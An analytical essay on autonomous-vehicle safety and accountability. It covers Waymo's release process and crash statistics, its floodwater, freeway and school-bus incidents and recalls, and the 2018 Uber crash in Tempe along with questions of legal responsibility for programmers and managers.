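| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles, by severity |
| Impeded progress | How often cars stop where they shouldn't, get stranded or hold up traffic |
| Rules of the road | How reliably cars obey traffic law |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
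| High severity | Situations likely to cause serious injury, and how often staff discover new ones |
| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each software bug |
| Risk management | Gaps between what the car should do and what it is likely to do |
| Field safety | Problems that appear in service, and whether they call for a suspension |

Each criterion has an owner, a technical expert who reports on how the new version performed. A steering committee of senior managers reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation, and the company's Safety Board then decides. The Board also approves the targets before each round of evaluation, which makes it harder to relax a target after a bad result.

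The process partly meets the tracing condition, which requires at least one person who both understands the system and accepts responsibility for it. The experts understand the system best, but the board is accountable for the decision. Because the experts present their findings in person and senior leaders can question them directly, a board member has a good opportunity to learn what she is approving.

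A version can miss a target and still be approved, because failing a single criterion doesn't automatically block a release. Favarò and colleagues report, though, that a single event has blocked a whole release. This flexibility is reasonable when the evidence is so mixed, but it makes the result depend heavily on the board's judgement. Outsiders can't tell how strict the board is, because Waymo hasn't published its targets and the people who write and review its safety case all work for the company, although they are independent of those who run the tests.

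Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes this as more detail than any other autonomous-vehicle company had made public. Even if that is right, disclosing more than other companies is a low standard for an industry that tests its judgements on public roads.

### Conditions on a release

Besides accepting or rejecting a version, the board can leave dense fog out of the ODD, start with a few cars, limit the total mileage, or have the cars drive more of those miles in cities where the company understands the conditions well.

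A mileage limit reduces the harm a fleet can do if the predicted crash rate is wrong. Suppose staff expect one serious crash every 5 million miles but can't rule out one every million miles. If the board allows only 500,000 miles at first, the expected number of serious crashes is 0.1 at the predicted rate and 0.5 at the worst rate staff consider possible. Without the limit, a large fleet could drive 500,000 miles in a day or two and continue for weeks before anyone saw a pattern.

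Government can also refuse deployment. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) must approve the operational design domain (ODD) for Waymo's driverless service, and the state's Public Utilities Commission must also approve some expansions. In November 2025, the DMV opened the whole Bay Area and most of Southern California to Waymo (CBS News, *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*, 2025). Cities and schools have much less power. Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road at certain hours, but the company declined.

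### Safer than whom?

"Safe enough" usually means safer than a human driver, so the company or the regulator has to decide which human drivers to compare the vehicle with. Imagine that drivers overall average four injury crashes per million miles, while sober and attentive drivers average two. A robotaxi that averages three is safer than the average driver but less safe than a sober and attentive one.

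The average driver is the right comparison for predicting how many people will get hurt if robotaxis replace current traffic, but a poor standard for judging conduct. We don't excuse a taxi driver for running somebody over just because drunk drivers do it more often. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 refers to careful and competent human drivers instead of average ones.

*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds that a United Nations regulation and a European one both use human driving as their baseline. Only the European one ties the comparison to the system's operating conditions. That matters for a car that drives only in good weather, because human drivers also crash less in good weather.

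In collision tests, Waymo compares its cars with NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), a model of an unimpaired driver who is already looking at the danger. The company's figure of 14 mph for an attentive driver in Santa Monica probably came from this model. No real driver is attentive all the time, so the model sets a demanding standard for reactions. It doesn't test how well the car avoids getting into conflicts, because each scenario starts with somebody else causing one. Waymo also grades the scenarios in groups, so a car can do worse than the model in one scenario and make up for it in others.

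Some critics want autonomous vehicles held to a higher standard than human driving. Robert Sumwalt, a former head of the NTSB, told CBS News in 2025 that they should be. Streetsblog NYC (2026) conceded that being safer than humans is "better than nothing" but called human driving far too low a bar.

### What the crash figures show

The best recent comparison by an outside body is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. It found that driverless Waymo cars had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years.

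IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) compares crashes from 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's cars drove about 50 million driverless miles and people drove about 222 billion. Waymo had 64 driverless crashes that were included in the comparison, while human drivers would have had about 200 over the same distance. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower. Its cars were also 40 per cent less likely to be hit from behind, which is evidence against the concern that cautious robotaxis cause other drivers to run into them.

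The main weakness is the choice of which crashes to count. Robotaxi companies must report even small scrapes, while about half of human drivers' crashes are never reported to the police. The researchers therefore read the description of each robotaxi crash and kept only the 22 per cent that they judged a reasonable person would have reported. Another reader might have kept more, but even if the researchers had wrongly discarded as many driverless Waymo crashes as they kept, the rate would still be 36 per cent below the human one. The human rate is also probably too low, because people fail to report many crashes that they should.

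Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The study has no rates for other companies because they don't publish their driverless mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead, which doesn't require mileage, so it covers every company but doesn't measure how often any of them crashes.

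Insurance claims provide a different kind of check. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re covering 25.3 million miles. Property-damage claims were 88 per cent lower and injury claims 92 per cent lower than for human drivers. The advantage was almost as large over people driving recent cars with modern safety features. Human Progress quotes Waymo's count of two injury claims, both still open, against an expected 26. The count is small, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a difference that large.

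In the most recent figures, which run through June 2026, Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, or about three compared with 58 expected at the human rate. The company uses crash reports that it must file with the government and publishes a list of them, so others can repeat the analysis. It also adjusts the human rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, is an earlier, peer-reviewed version of this work covering 56.7 million miles. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific* (2026) describes newer peer-reviewed research from the company that accounts for time of day as well as place.

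Together, these sources are strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers on the city streets where they operate. They don't support the same conclusion about Tesla or Zoox. They also omit freeways, an important setting, because Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets.

The number of crashes can rise even as the crash rate falls. In Los Angeles, accidents involving Waymo cars tripled in a year as the company added vehicles, although the rate per mile is falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

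### What an average can hide

A car can be safe overall and still do one thing very badly. If a flaw had caused four more driverless crashes in the insurers' study, Waymo's advantage would have dropped from 68 per cent to 66, and hardly anyone would have noticed. But if all four had happened in construction zones, the people working there would have faced a serious and avoidable danger.

Crash figures also leave out dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause a crash. If a robotaxi drives through a closed lane between two groups of workers without hitting anyone, the distance still counts towards the company's safe mileage.

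Fleet-wide failures are also hard to see in an average. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reports that a power cut in San Francisco left Waymo cars stopped in the middle of streets, and that at least a hundred Baidu taxis stopped in traffic in a Chinese city in April 2026. A hundred cars stranded in one evening add as much to the yearly rate per mile as a hundred stranded over the whole year, but they are much harder for a city to cope with because an ambulance may need to get through.

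A release decision therefore needs evidence about particular behaviours as well as the overall rate. When a behaviour proves unsafe, the company can try to correct it or stop operating the cars in places where that behaviour matters.

### Floodwater

An empty Waymo car drove into floodwater in San Antonio in April 2026 and ended up in a creek. Waymo issued a recall, suspended service in six cities, and said it would refine how it operates in heavy rain and keep its cars out of areas where flash floods could occur, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026).

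These measures change the ODD, so they can work even if the software never learns to recognise deep water, as long as someone withdraws the cars in time. Rainfall is a poor guide to when to withdraw them, because Waymo's cars can handle heavy rain, and a street can flood because of a blocked drain or heavy rain uphill. The safe area changes during a storm, so the company has to track it using forecasts, alerts and live reports.

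Waymo was late again in pausing service on November 18, when it stopped its San Francisco cars only after several had got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Its cars had met the same hazard in Texas seven months earlier. Waymo could have paused service when heavy rain was forecast, before the first car got stuck, but doing so would also have meant cancelling rides on some evenings when the streets stayed passable.

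### Freeway construction zones

Waymo knew where problems could arise when it started offering freeway rides in November 2025. One of its engineering directors, Pierre Kreitmann, noted then that collisions are more severe at freeway speeds and that construction and policing can differ from city streets, according to Baron, in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*.

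Waymo's cars began entering closed construction zones within months. The company paused freeway rides in May 2026 and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The recall report described more than a dozen incursions, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), a reposted news article, quotes two possible causes from the filing: the cars failed to recognise the zone, or they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. In the second case, better detection alone wouldn't have been enough, because a car could have recognised the cones and driven between them anyway.

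Waymo updated the software and returned to freeways in July. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into a section of US Route 101 that was closed for construction near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every California freeway on 11 November. In a statement made public on the 17th, the agency called them an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. Kelety (2026) reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the ban will last until Waymo demonstrates that it has corrected the problem. Waymo pointed out that the encounters on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. It also suspended freeway rides in its other markets but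 is still testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel.

The ban is a more certain safeguard than the July update was. A car that stays off the freeway can't enter a closed freeway lane, whatever errors its software makes. The ban is also easy to enforce, because freeways are mapped and their locations don't change with the weather. But it makes trips slower, and the cars spend more time on streets with pedestrians and cyclists.

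Somebody at Waymo wrongly judged in July that the update was good enough. Whether that judgement was also careless depends on what the tests had shown. If the cars had handled hundreds of varied construction zones with an operator on board, the company was unlucky or had chosen a poor sample. If the tests had mainly repeated the situations that led to the recall, it should have waited. Waymo hasn't published enough to settle this. The DMV's order at least means that Waymo must now persuade an outside body before its cars return.

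### The cost of waiting

Waiting for better evidence can also lead to more deaths. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a RAND study by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, concluded that releasing cars only somewhat safer than the average driver would usually save more lives than waiting for nearly perfect ones.

If, for example, people drive 100 billion miles a year at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, 1,090 people die each year. Cars that are 10 per cent safer would prevent 109 of those deaths a year, so a five-year delay would result in 545 additional deaths. Early release may also help the cars improve faster, because developers learn from what happens on the road. Kalra warned in 2016 that standards could be strict enough to prevent widespread deployment, which she called the true test of safety.

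But the argument depends on the cars being safer. If they are 10 per cent more dangerous, the same decision adds 109 deaths a year, and the mileage calculation means that nobody can rule this out before release. The argument also assumes that release is a single decision, but a company can release its software on city streets and hold it back from freeways, or begin with a small fleet. Most of the lives at stake depend on large-scale use, so a few months of caution at the start would lead to relatively few additional deaths.

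Many people also object that the pedestrians, cyclists and road workers around an early robotaxi never agreed to take part in a trial, and that the people who die because of an early mistake may not be the ones who would have benefited later. According to Baron, Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said in 2025 that she believed society would accept a death caused by a robotaxi if companies were transparent about safety. Even if she is right, society's acceptance would not mean that the person killed had consented to the risk.

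We accept the risk from new teenage drivers without consenting to each one, partly because a public authority sets the driving test and can take away the licence. A similar arrangement could justify exposing people to robotaxis without asking each of them, provided the authority sees the evidence and is accountable to the people exposed. California's system only partly fits this description. The DMV can restrict the cars, but state senator Dave Cortese complained before the freeway launch that Waymo was expanding with as little local control as possible.

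The objection is weaker when robotaxis reduce the risk to people who never consented. Waymo reports 86 per cent fewer crashes that injure cyclists than human drivers have, so a cyclist in one of its cities is probably safer when a robotaxi replaces a human driver. Waymo can't make the same claim about the construction workers on Route 101, because its comparison with human drivers excludes freeways.

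## Who was in control in the Tempe crash of 2018?

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue, a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber test car hit her at 39 mph and killed her. This was the first recorded pedestrian death in a collision with a self-driving car. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with its own automated driving system (ADS), which was driving at the time. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat in the driver's seat to supervise the system.

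The car recorded, almost moment by moment, what its software detected and what Vasquez did. Uber's choices over the previous months are also unusually well documented, because federal investigators asked about them.

### The last six seconds

Uber's software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It predicted the object's path from where that kind of object usually goes and where this one had already been. But whenever it changed the classification, it discarded the object's earlier positions, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but the software kept treating her as a new object with no history of movement.

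The table follows the timeline in the NTSB's final report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still, not in the car's path |
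| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and travelling along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, with no room left to steer around it; the software detects an emergency and holds off braking |
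| 0.2 | Bicycle | The software sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | Vasquez turns the steering wheel |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. The car lost about 5 mph during these seconds, but mainly because it was approaching a right turn.

The software held off braking 1.2 seconds before impact because of Uber's rules for emergencies. These defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. The software then suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked that the hazard was real. It didn't alert her when that second began. Afterwards, it would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and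 slow gently. It was not designed to brake hard only to reduce the severity of an unavoidable impact.

Vasquez looked down towards the bottom of the centre console about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. She braked 0.7 seconds after the car hit Herzberg. Records from a video service showed that her phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had put her personal phone away and was attending to the tablet that displayed information from the ADS, but the tablet recorded no interaction at that time.

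The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time. Tempe's police chief had at first called the crash unavoidable, and the video from the car makes the road look very dark. Investigators who went to the site at the same hour a few days later could see much better than the video suggests.

### How much difference did the one-second delay make?

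A rough calculation suggests that removing the delay alone would have achieved little. Uber limited the car's deceleration to 7 metres per second squared and the rate at which deceleration could increase to 5 metres per second cubed. Braking would therefore have taken 1.4 seconds to reach its permitted maximum, and the car was only 1.2 seconds from Herzberg. If it had begun braking at once under these limits, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph. After the crash, Uber raised the limit on the rate of increase from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed. With that limit and no delay, the car would have hit her at about 23 mph, and she would have been much more likely to survive.

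The wrong predictions mattered more. When the software first classified Herzberg as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 160 feet away. Even with its original limits, it could have stopped in about 140 feet. So if the software had remembered where she had been and worked out that she was crossing, it could have stopped without any emergency braking. (These figures assume that the brakes start from zero and respond perfectly.)

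### What Uber had chosen beforehand

The software did not account for people who cross outside a crosswalk. It assigned them no goal, although it could still use their speed to predict that they would cross if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. Both this rule and the rule that discarded an object's earlier positions were safety parameters in the broad sense. The NTSB recorded no reason for either.

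Uber knew that people crossed roads outside crosswalks. It used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators to watch for them, and operators said they met such pedestrians routinely. By the time of the crash, Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. The central reservation on Mill Avenue had a decorative brick path that looked like a walkway, though signs directed pedestrians to the crosswalk. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks.

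The limits on braking were safety parameters too. Uber suppressed action because it was worried about false alarms. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay might be reasonable in a system still under development, but it objected to combining the delay with preventing hard braking when a collision had become unavoidable, since this left the car with little protection against the system's errors.

The XC90 came with Volvo's emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians but switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Disabling it was a testing choice, because it determined which safeguards a prototype had on public roads. Uber and Volvo explained that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might interfere with each other. The brakes also could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's if they conflicted.

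Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg might have walked. With Volvo's braking system, the car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo sold the system, however, and assumed in the simulation that the sensors worked perfectly. The car was also travelling at about 43 mph, the top of the range in which the system was designed to help pedestrians. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, re-created the crash on a closed course with a standard XC90 and a dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

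Uber overcame the technical obstacles before it resumed testing in December 2018, by changing its radar frequency and agreeing with Volvo on which system's braking command would take priority. It could have delayed testing in Tempe until it had made these changes.

Uber had also cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. Until the autumn of 2017, one employee watched the road while another recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver. It said that a new tablet made recording simple enough for the driver to do, and that the change let it run more test cars. This was mainly a testing choice, but it was also a deployment decision because it put more cars on the road. Fortune (2019) noted that Cruise, a competitor owned by General Motors, used two people. Some Uber employees had reportedly warned managers that someone working alone would find it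 hard to stay alert.

Uber also chose to check on its operators infrequently during testing, even after they began working alone. Every car had a camera facing the operator, but managers usually watched the recordings only after somebody had reported a possible violation. They gave investigators no particular reason for checking so seldom. From April 2017 to February 2018, these checks caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones, and Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Those cases should have suggested to managers that other operators were using phones without being caught, but investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash.

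Finally, Uber decided where and when to test. It allowed its cars to drive in Tempe at up to 45 mph, by day or night. Arizona didn't require an application, so no public body examined the plan first. When Uber resumed testing, it kept to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, with two people in each car.

### Did the car respond to the right reasons?

Uber's car failed the factual half of the tracking condition, which requires a vehicle's behaviour to vary with the morally relevant facts. Until a fifth of a second before impact, it would have driven at almost exactly the same speed if Mill Avenue had been empty.

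The car did follow its engineers' decisions. They had specified a one-second wait to keep it from braking for things that weren't there, and it waited exactly that long. On Veluwenkamp's account, this isn't enough for control, because the car must respond to the reason the engineers ought to have acted on. That reason was that a person was in the road, and neither the software's predictions nor its braking responded to it in time.

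Uber could reply that this judges only part of its system. The company never claimed that the software could handle every emergency, and it put an operator in the car for those it couldn't. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory, a car and the people who supervise it can form one system. With an alert operator, that system would probably have stopped for Herzberg.

Uber needed good grounds for expecting the operator to stay alert. The NTSB cites decades of research on *automation complacency*, the tendency of people to pay less attention to a machine the more reliable it is, and so to miss its failures. Vasquez, the operator, had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber's safety plan therefore depended on her watching for rare failures, which people are known to do badly, and the company had just made this harder by removing the second person from the car.

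### Who understood the system and could answer for it?

Vasquez largely meets the tracing condition, which requires one person who both understands the system and knows she is responsible for it. She had completed a three-week training programme that covered the system's limitations, and she knew that operators had to watch the road and could lose their jobs for using a phone. Yet she spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down towards the console, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. It's hard to see how she could have thought this was compatible with her job.

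But the operator's responsibility was limited, because she hadn't chosen the prediction rules or the braking limits. It isn't clear from the investigation whether anyone had told her that the software would wait a second in an emergency without alerting her. An operator who believed that the car would brake for a pedestrian might relax more than one who knew it might not. So although she was responsible for failing to watch the road, responsibility for making a pedestrian's life depend on one person's attention traces to Uber.

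It's harder to single out one person at Uber. Engineers must have known how the braking rules worked, and those rules relied on an alert operator. Operations managers knew that operators worked alone and that some used their phones. Somebody needed to put these facts together, but Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division and no formal safety plan. It gave a safety manager's duties to its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management.

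The head of operations was arguably still "in a position to understand" the risk, which would satisfy the tracing condition. But preventing the crash would have required someone with both the expertise to recognise the danger and the authority to stop the tests.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash and absorbs the impact, protecting the people inside. Madeleine Clare Elish, an American researcher, used it as a metaphor for what can happen to people who work with automated systems. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest human takes the blame for the failure of a system she barely controlled, which protects the company that built it and the technology's reputation.

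David Abbink, a professor at Delft, applies the idea to partly automated cars in *Ensuring that humans don't become a machine's moral crumple zone* (TU Delft, 2023). He argues that companies automate whatever they can and leave the user to deal with anything the system can't handle. In his view, it's fair to hold someone responsible only if she can realistically intervene. He also mentions simulation studies in which people blamed the driver even when they knew the driver couldn't reasonably be held responsible. If juries think this way, companies may escape blame without having to argue for it.

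Vasquez fits the metaphor only in part. Abbink's clearest cases involve drivers who have no time to react, but Vasquez would have had enough time if she had been watching. It would be wrong to call her an innocent bystander to the machine's failure, and doing so would make it harder to defend operators who couldn't have done anything.

Uber had assigned Rafaela Vasquez, the safety operator, to catch whatever the software missed, in conditions where people predictably miss things. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight and the decision of the pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. The NTSB doesn't assign legal blame, and its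 findings could be read as describing a shared failure, but only Vasquez faced criminal charges.

### The prosecution

Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, handed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County because they had worked with Uber on a campaign against drunk driving. In March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part and sent the question of charges against the operator back to Maricopa County.

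In August 2020, a grand jury there indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to a lesser offence, endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of probation. Because the case ended in a plea, no jury decided her share of the responsibility.

The difference in treatment has a reasonable explanation. The case against Vasquez concerned one person, recorded on video doing something her employer had forbidden. To convict somebody for writing the prediction rules, prosecutors would have had to identify who wrote them, establish what that person knew, and connect a decision made long before the crash to a death that another person's negligence also helped cause. But if prosecutors always charge whoever is simplest to prosecute, developers have less reason to fear the consequences of decisions that affect far more people.

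### Can a programmer be in control?

The legal scholar Marta Bo opens *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* (2024) with the Tempe crash, which she thinks is typical of a tendency to hold users responsible instead of developers. She asks whether a programmer could commit the physical part of a crime such as manslaughter or negligent homicide, which requires the programmer's conduct to have caused a death. She also discusses autonomous weapons, and most of the reasoning is the same for both.

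Criminal courts usually begin with the *but-for* test, which counts an act as a cause of a death if the death wouldn't have happened without it. The test works well when one person shoots another, but badly for a self-driving car, because too many acts pass it. Herzberg wouldn't have died that night without the engineers who wrote the prediction rules. The same is true of the mechanic who replaced the car's tyres three days earlier, if the car couldn't have gone out on the old ones, yet nobody thinks the mechanic killed her.

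Bo therefore turns to theories that limit who can be held responsible. In American law, the test is often whether the result was a foreseeable consequence of the act. In some German theories, it is whether the act created or increased a risk of the kind the law was meant to prevent. Another approach, which scholars have proposed for international crimes, limits a person's responsibility, based on her role, to dangers that she creates through her work and can avoid.

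Combining these ideas, Bo argues that a programmer has causal control over a harm when the programmer could understand and foresee the risk and had a duty to prevent it as part of the job (a *functional obligation*). Bo presents this as a legal counterpart of the tracing condition, with a requirement to foresee a system's risks replacing the requirement to understand its possible effects.

Control in this sense isn't enough to convict a programmer, because prosecutors would also have to prove a guilty state of mind. She would be *reckless* if she consciously disregarded a substantial risk, and *negligent* if she should have noticed the risk but didn't.

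Bo leaves several risks outside programmers' control, or mostly so:

- Mislabelled training data, for instance when somebody has marked a pedestrian as a post, if the programmer couldn't have foreseen the error.
- Failures in communication between cars, or false information from another company's car.
- Hacking, unless the programmer could have foreseen the attack and should have protected against it.
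- Unforeseeable behaviour by other people, such as a pedestrian who slips and falls into the road.
- A badly designed display or control that causes the driver not to act, because designing it isn't the programmer's job.

Software that learns its behaviour from large amounts of data is an unsettled case. Bo would have a court consider whether the programmer could have foreseen the particular risk, or whether it came from the software interacting unpredictably with its surroundings.

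Some of these exclusions are too quick. A programmer may not label images herself, but she may well be responsible for checking a sample of the labels, and labelling errors are among the most predictable problems in machine learning. Excluding displays is fair to programmers, but somebody designed the display. Bo acknowledges that "programmer" is a simplification and that many people develop a car, which makes responsibility hard to divide.

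### Applying Bo's criteria to Tempe

The lack of any provision for people crossing away from crosswalks meets both of her criteria most clearly. The company foresaw such crossings well enough to train its operators for them, and predicting where people will walk was the job of whoever wrote the prediction software. Herzberg's behaviour was unlawful and possibly affected by drugs, but it was not an unforeseeable slip. She walked across an open, lit road, and the car's sensors detected her more than five seconds before the impact.

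Uber could also have avoided the danger. In a simulation of the crash with software from September 2018, the car recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, braked, and didn't hit her. Uber ran this simulation itself, and its engineers knew by then exactly which scene the software had to handle. Still, they fixed the problem in about six months, which suggests that it was within their abilities.

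The rule that discarded an object's history is a slightly harder case. The engineers were just as clearly responsible for it, and they knew that the software would sometimes reclassify an object. But they may not have realised that it could reclassify the same person repeatedly, discarding the record of her movement each time. Whether they should have realised this depends on what their tests had shown.

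An engineer setting the braking limits could foresee that a one-second delay would sometimes matter in an emergency, but she could argue that she had reasonably relied on the operator. If she set the limits when each car carried two people, her argument is fairly strong, and the managers who later removed one of them needed to check whether the limits were still safe.

Bo's account leaves out those managers because staffing and supervision aren't a programmer's duties. But her criteria extend to them, since supervising operators was part of their job and 18 violations of the phone rule made another one foreseeable. By this standard, the case against the managers may be at least as strong as the one against the engineers.

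A defence lawyer would probably argue that Vasquez's conduct broke the chain of causation. Bo describes a theory that helps to answer this, under which people remain responsible despite a later cause if their own actions contributed to it. Uber didn't make Vasquez stream a television programme, but it left her alone for hours with a monotonous task and seldom checked on her. This gives a prosecutor a good reply if the defendant is a manager, but a less convincing one if the defendant is an engineer who wrote prediction software and had no say in how the operators worked.

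Even a strong case on causation might not have led to a conviction. Criminal negligence in the United States generally requires a gross departure from reasonable care, and testing an imperfect prototype with a trained person at the wheel was common in the industry. A prosecutor would also have needed to prove what a named individual knew or should have known. The NTSB described failures by the company and its departments, as suited a safety inquiry, but didn't identify who at Uber had decided that the software needn't account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

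## Can developers correct a fleet already on the road?

Uber suspended testing for nine months after the Tempe crash and changed its software in the meantime. A company that carries passengers every day would rather fix faults through software updates while its cars keep running. Since the autumn of 2025, Waymo has been using such updates to try to stop its cars from passing stopped school buses.

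An American school bus has flashing red lights and a stop sign on a hinged arm that extends while children get on or off. Other traffic must generally wait until the lights are off and the arm is back in place. Children may cross the road directly in front of the bus, where the bus hides them from passing drivers.

### Reports from Atlanta and Austin

Atlanta's public schools reported six cases of Waymo cars passing their buses between May and 11 November 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). A television station showed video of one case in September, and NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October.

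NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes that case. The car came out of a side street to the right of the bus and stopped. It then steered around the front of the bus, near the students getting off, and drove away down the other side, past the stop arm. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably already happened.

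Austin's school district had recorded more of them. In a letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), the district counted 19 violations between the start of the school year and 20 November, or about 1.5 a week. In one case, a Waymo car drove past the bus while a student who had just walked in front of the car was still in the road.

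### A rule about getting out of the way

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which the company filed that December. Its engineers had designed the cars to avoid impeding priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. On 20 August, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do, and by mid-September it had deployed this version widely. A car could then go wrong in four steps:

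1. The car stopped, or began to stop, for a school bus with its lights flashing.
2. The software predicted what the bus and other nearby vehicles were about to do.
3. From these predictions, it calculated that the car might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle.
4. It gave priority to getting out of the way, and the car drove on while the stop arm was still out.

The rule has a sensible aim, since a robotaxi that blocks a bus can delay forty people, and Waymo's safety case includes a criterion for cars that hold up traffic. But a car waiting beside a bus that is picking up children isn't delaying it, because the bus isn't about to leave. Even if the car were blocking the bus, a short delay would matter much less than a child's safety. The software misidentified what the bus was doing, and the order of priorities allowed that error to override the stop sign.

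Uber's car in Tempe waited exactly as long as its engineers had specified. Waymo's engineers had stated their aim in general terms, and the software applied it in a situation where they would surely have wanted the car to stay still. Traffic law also required it to stay still, so Waymo's cars followed neither the law nor their developers' considered reasons.

The November update stopped the software from prioritising getting out of the way over staying still for a school bus with its signals on. This was a good correction because it works even if the software again misjudges what the bus driver intends to do, provided it recognises the signals.

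The rule about priority vehicles had been in the software before August and hadn't caused this behaviour. But the predictions it used had changed, and the new ones may well have been more accurate on average. To find the fault before release, testers would have needed to run the complete system beside a stopped bus with its lights flashing, for long enough that the car might set off again. Waymo didn't say in the recall report whether anybody had done this.

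Atlanta's count also goes back to May, three months before the August release, so at least one car seems to have passed a bus for some other reason. Waymo should have realized from this that fixing the fault might not be enough.

### Updating 3,067 cars

The first case Waymo traced to the fault occurred on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on. Waymo found this case through its own monitoring. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events identified the cause. On 30 October, the company's Field Safety Committee decided to send a correction before the next scheduled release, and the cars received it in stages between 5 and 17 November.

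The process took eight weeks from the first known case to the last updated car. Owners of private cars often have to take them to a dealer for a recall repair, and some never do. Waymo owned all 3,067 affected cars, so it could update them without asking anyone. But the same update system had also spread the fault, through the August release.

Companies install updates in stages so that a software mistake doesn't reach every car at once, but this leaves some cars with the old fault for longer. Waymo wrote to the Austin district on 5 November, the first day of the rollout, and the district understood the letter to mean that updates were in place to solve the problem. Five more violations followed. The latest, three days before the rollout ended, was on 14 November, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. The cars involved may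 not have had the update yet, so these five cases don't show that it failed. Waymo could have avoided them by keeping cars still waiting for the update off the road at school times, which would have affected about nine school days.

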